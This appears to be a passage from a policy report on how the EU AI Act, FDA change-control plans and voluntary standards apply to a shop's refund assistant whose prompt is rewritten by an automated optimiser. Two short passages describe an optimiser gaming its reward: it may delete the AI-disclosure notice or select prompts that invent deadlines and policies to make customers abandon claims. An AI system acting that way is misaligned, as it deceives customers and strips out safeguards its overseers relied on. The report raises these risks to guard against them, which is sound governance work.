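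Prompt rewriting arguably counts as learning under the Act. The Act's own explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An optimiser that uses yesterday's conversations to change today's refund decisions fits this description, and the passage doesn't mention a model's weights. CERRE gives learning from user interactions as an example of what the exception covers. A definition limited to weights would also let a provider avoid the duty on feedback loops by storing the same lessons in a prompt.

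However, the exception covers systems that themselves continue to learn, and an optimiser is usually a separate program. The assistant stays the same until its owner edits it, and using software to write the edit doesn't obviously turn an ordinary update into learning. This argument is strongest when a person approves every version. CERRE also lists revised system prompts with new tools and data sources as changes, and discusses continued learning elsewhere, although it doesn't consider prompts that software rewrites.

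The arguments for including a system in the exception seem stronger for a closed loop, where the optimiser and the assistant work as one system that adapts to its users, than for a loop where a person approves each change. This would be odd, because the exception would apply more clearly to the loop with less human review.

The answer matters less than it first appears, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. A careful provider would describe the permitted changes in the initial assessment and also address feedback loops, which would put it in a good position on either reading.

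It is harder for a provider to determine a change in advance when nobody knows what the optimiser will write. A strict reading would require the provider to specify the exact changes, which would exclude most rewriting loops from the exception. CERRE instead says that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Under that reading, a provider could define a range of changes, but a loop that can write anything would still fall outside the exception.

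The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has studied how to measure whether a modified general-purpose model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. One approach is to compare answers to individual questions, and the shop could compare prompts the same way. If two prompts each get 423 of 460 cases right but disagree on 40 cases, switching between them would considerably change who gets a refund, even though their scores are equal.

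### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

American medical device regulation has the most developed method for defining such a range. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains the alternative, in which the manufacturer includes a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), consists of recommendations, but the agency's power to authorise a plan comes from a law that Congress passed in 2022.

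Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the three parts of a plan describe the planned modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. A change outside the plan may still need a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether one is needed.

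A plan for the shop's assistant might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The order of questions; the wording of explanations; the price above which a customer must supply a photograph, between $20 and $60 |
| Changes that need separate approval | Refund limits, login checks, new tools, the judge, and the handover of sensitive cases to staff |
| Development and testing | Conversations from verified customers; at most five candidates; 460 new cases at the gate; the full safety set |
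| Release | 5% of conversations for a week; automatic return to the old prompt if refunds double |
| Effects | Faster help for honest customers; more false claims for cheap items; possible changes to the fraud report that uses the assistant's notes |
| End of the plan | After six months, or when the model supplier changes the model |

This plan would allow the change in prompt 42, since its $40 threshold is within the range. The manager would have approved the range once, and the new rule could have gone live as soon as it passed its tests. This answers much of the complaint that human review is too slow, and the manager would spend time setting limits and tests instead of reading every edit.

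The plan needs limits on results as well as on subjects. Suppose the plan lets each new prompt lower the share of valid claims the assistant accepts by one percentage point from the previous prompt. Twelve monthly changes could then lower that share by 12 points without breaking the rule. The shop should instead compare every prompt with the one in use when the manager approved the plan.

Software must also be able to check whether an edit is within the range. This is easy for a price threshold but harder for the effect of new wording. The plan could allow a wording change only if the assistant makes the same refund decisions as before on nearly all of the test cases. Any other wording change would go to the manager.

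A safe change to one system can also disrupt another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' surgical risk, and two others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. An update to the first system improves its accuracy and complies with its change plan. But the update also slightly changes what the scores mean, so the other two systems may perform worse even though they haven't been modified. A new prompt could disrupt the shop's fraud report in the same way if it made the assistant describe damage differently.

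The biggest difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan from outside, whereas the shop would approve its own, and a manager who wants fewer interruptions has a reason to make the range wide. The auditor could partly make up for this by reviewing the plan before it takes effect. The FDA's model also works best when there is a reliable measure of whether a change worked, such as a confirmed diagnosis. The shop has such a measure for payments but not for fairness or courtesy.

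### Which duties reach an ordinary company

This table shows how the main rules apply in December 2026 to the shop's refund assistant and its hypothetical hiring tool, assuming the shop serves customers and recruits staff in the EU.

| Rule | Status | Refund assistant | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices | Binding | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, notice that a user is dealing with AI | Binding | Yes | Only if applicants deal with it directly |
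| AI Act, staff knowledge of AI | Binding | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
| GDPR | Binding | Yes | Yes |
| FDA change plans | Binding once authorised, for medical devices | No | No |
| NIST and ISO documents | Voluntary | By choice or contract | By choice or contract |
| State laws on frontier developers | Binding on those developers | No | No |

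A rewriting loop is more likely to break the duty to give notice by accident than any other duty. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* says that a chatbot handling customer queries must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the notice is a line in the system prompt, an optimiser may delete it because no test rewards keeping it. The shop should put the notice on the web page, where the optimiser can't edit it.

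The Act's ban on harmful manipulation could also matter, because an optimiser rewarded for each abandoned refund claim might select prompts that produce false deadlines or invented policies. The ban requires significant harm, so an annoying reply wouldn't breach it, but it covers effects as well as aims. Consumer law may apply to less harmful cases. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, with no exception for text generated by software.

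Using a supplier's optimiser probably doesn't transfer responsibility either. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) discusses the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. The guidelines define a deployer as the organisation responsible for deciding to use a system and for how it uses it, which doesn't necessarily require technical control. They aren't binding, but they suggest that the shop keeps its own duties even if nobody there wrote the prompt.

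The shop must rely on voluntary documents for guidance on most of the sample record. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A company could use these to assign responsibility for the loop, list the people it affects, choose tests and respond to failures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. Because the certificate covers how a company manages AI, it doesn't show that anyone tested prompt 42, and it doesn't replace compliance with the AI Act. A contract can make either document binding on the shop, for example if a large customer insists on it.

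The new American state laws on frontier developers are less relevant to the shop because they apply to companies that develop the most capable general models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and California also requires reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois SB 315 also concerns frontier developers.

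Rewriting a prompt isn't training, and it uses far less computing power. On a model with 100 billion parameters, Wahi's 45 million tokens would take roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of California's threshold. These laws don't require the shop to record any changes to its refund rules, though it may benefit from what they require its model supplier to publish.
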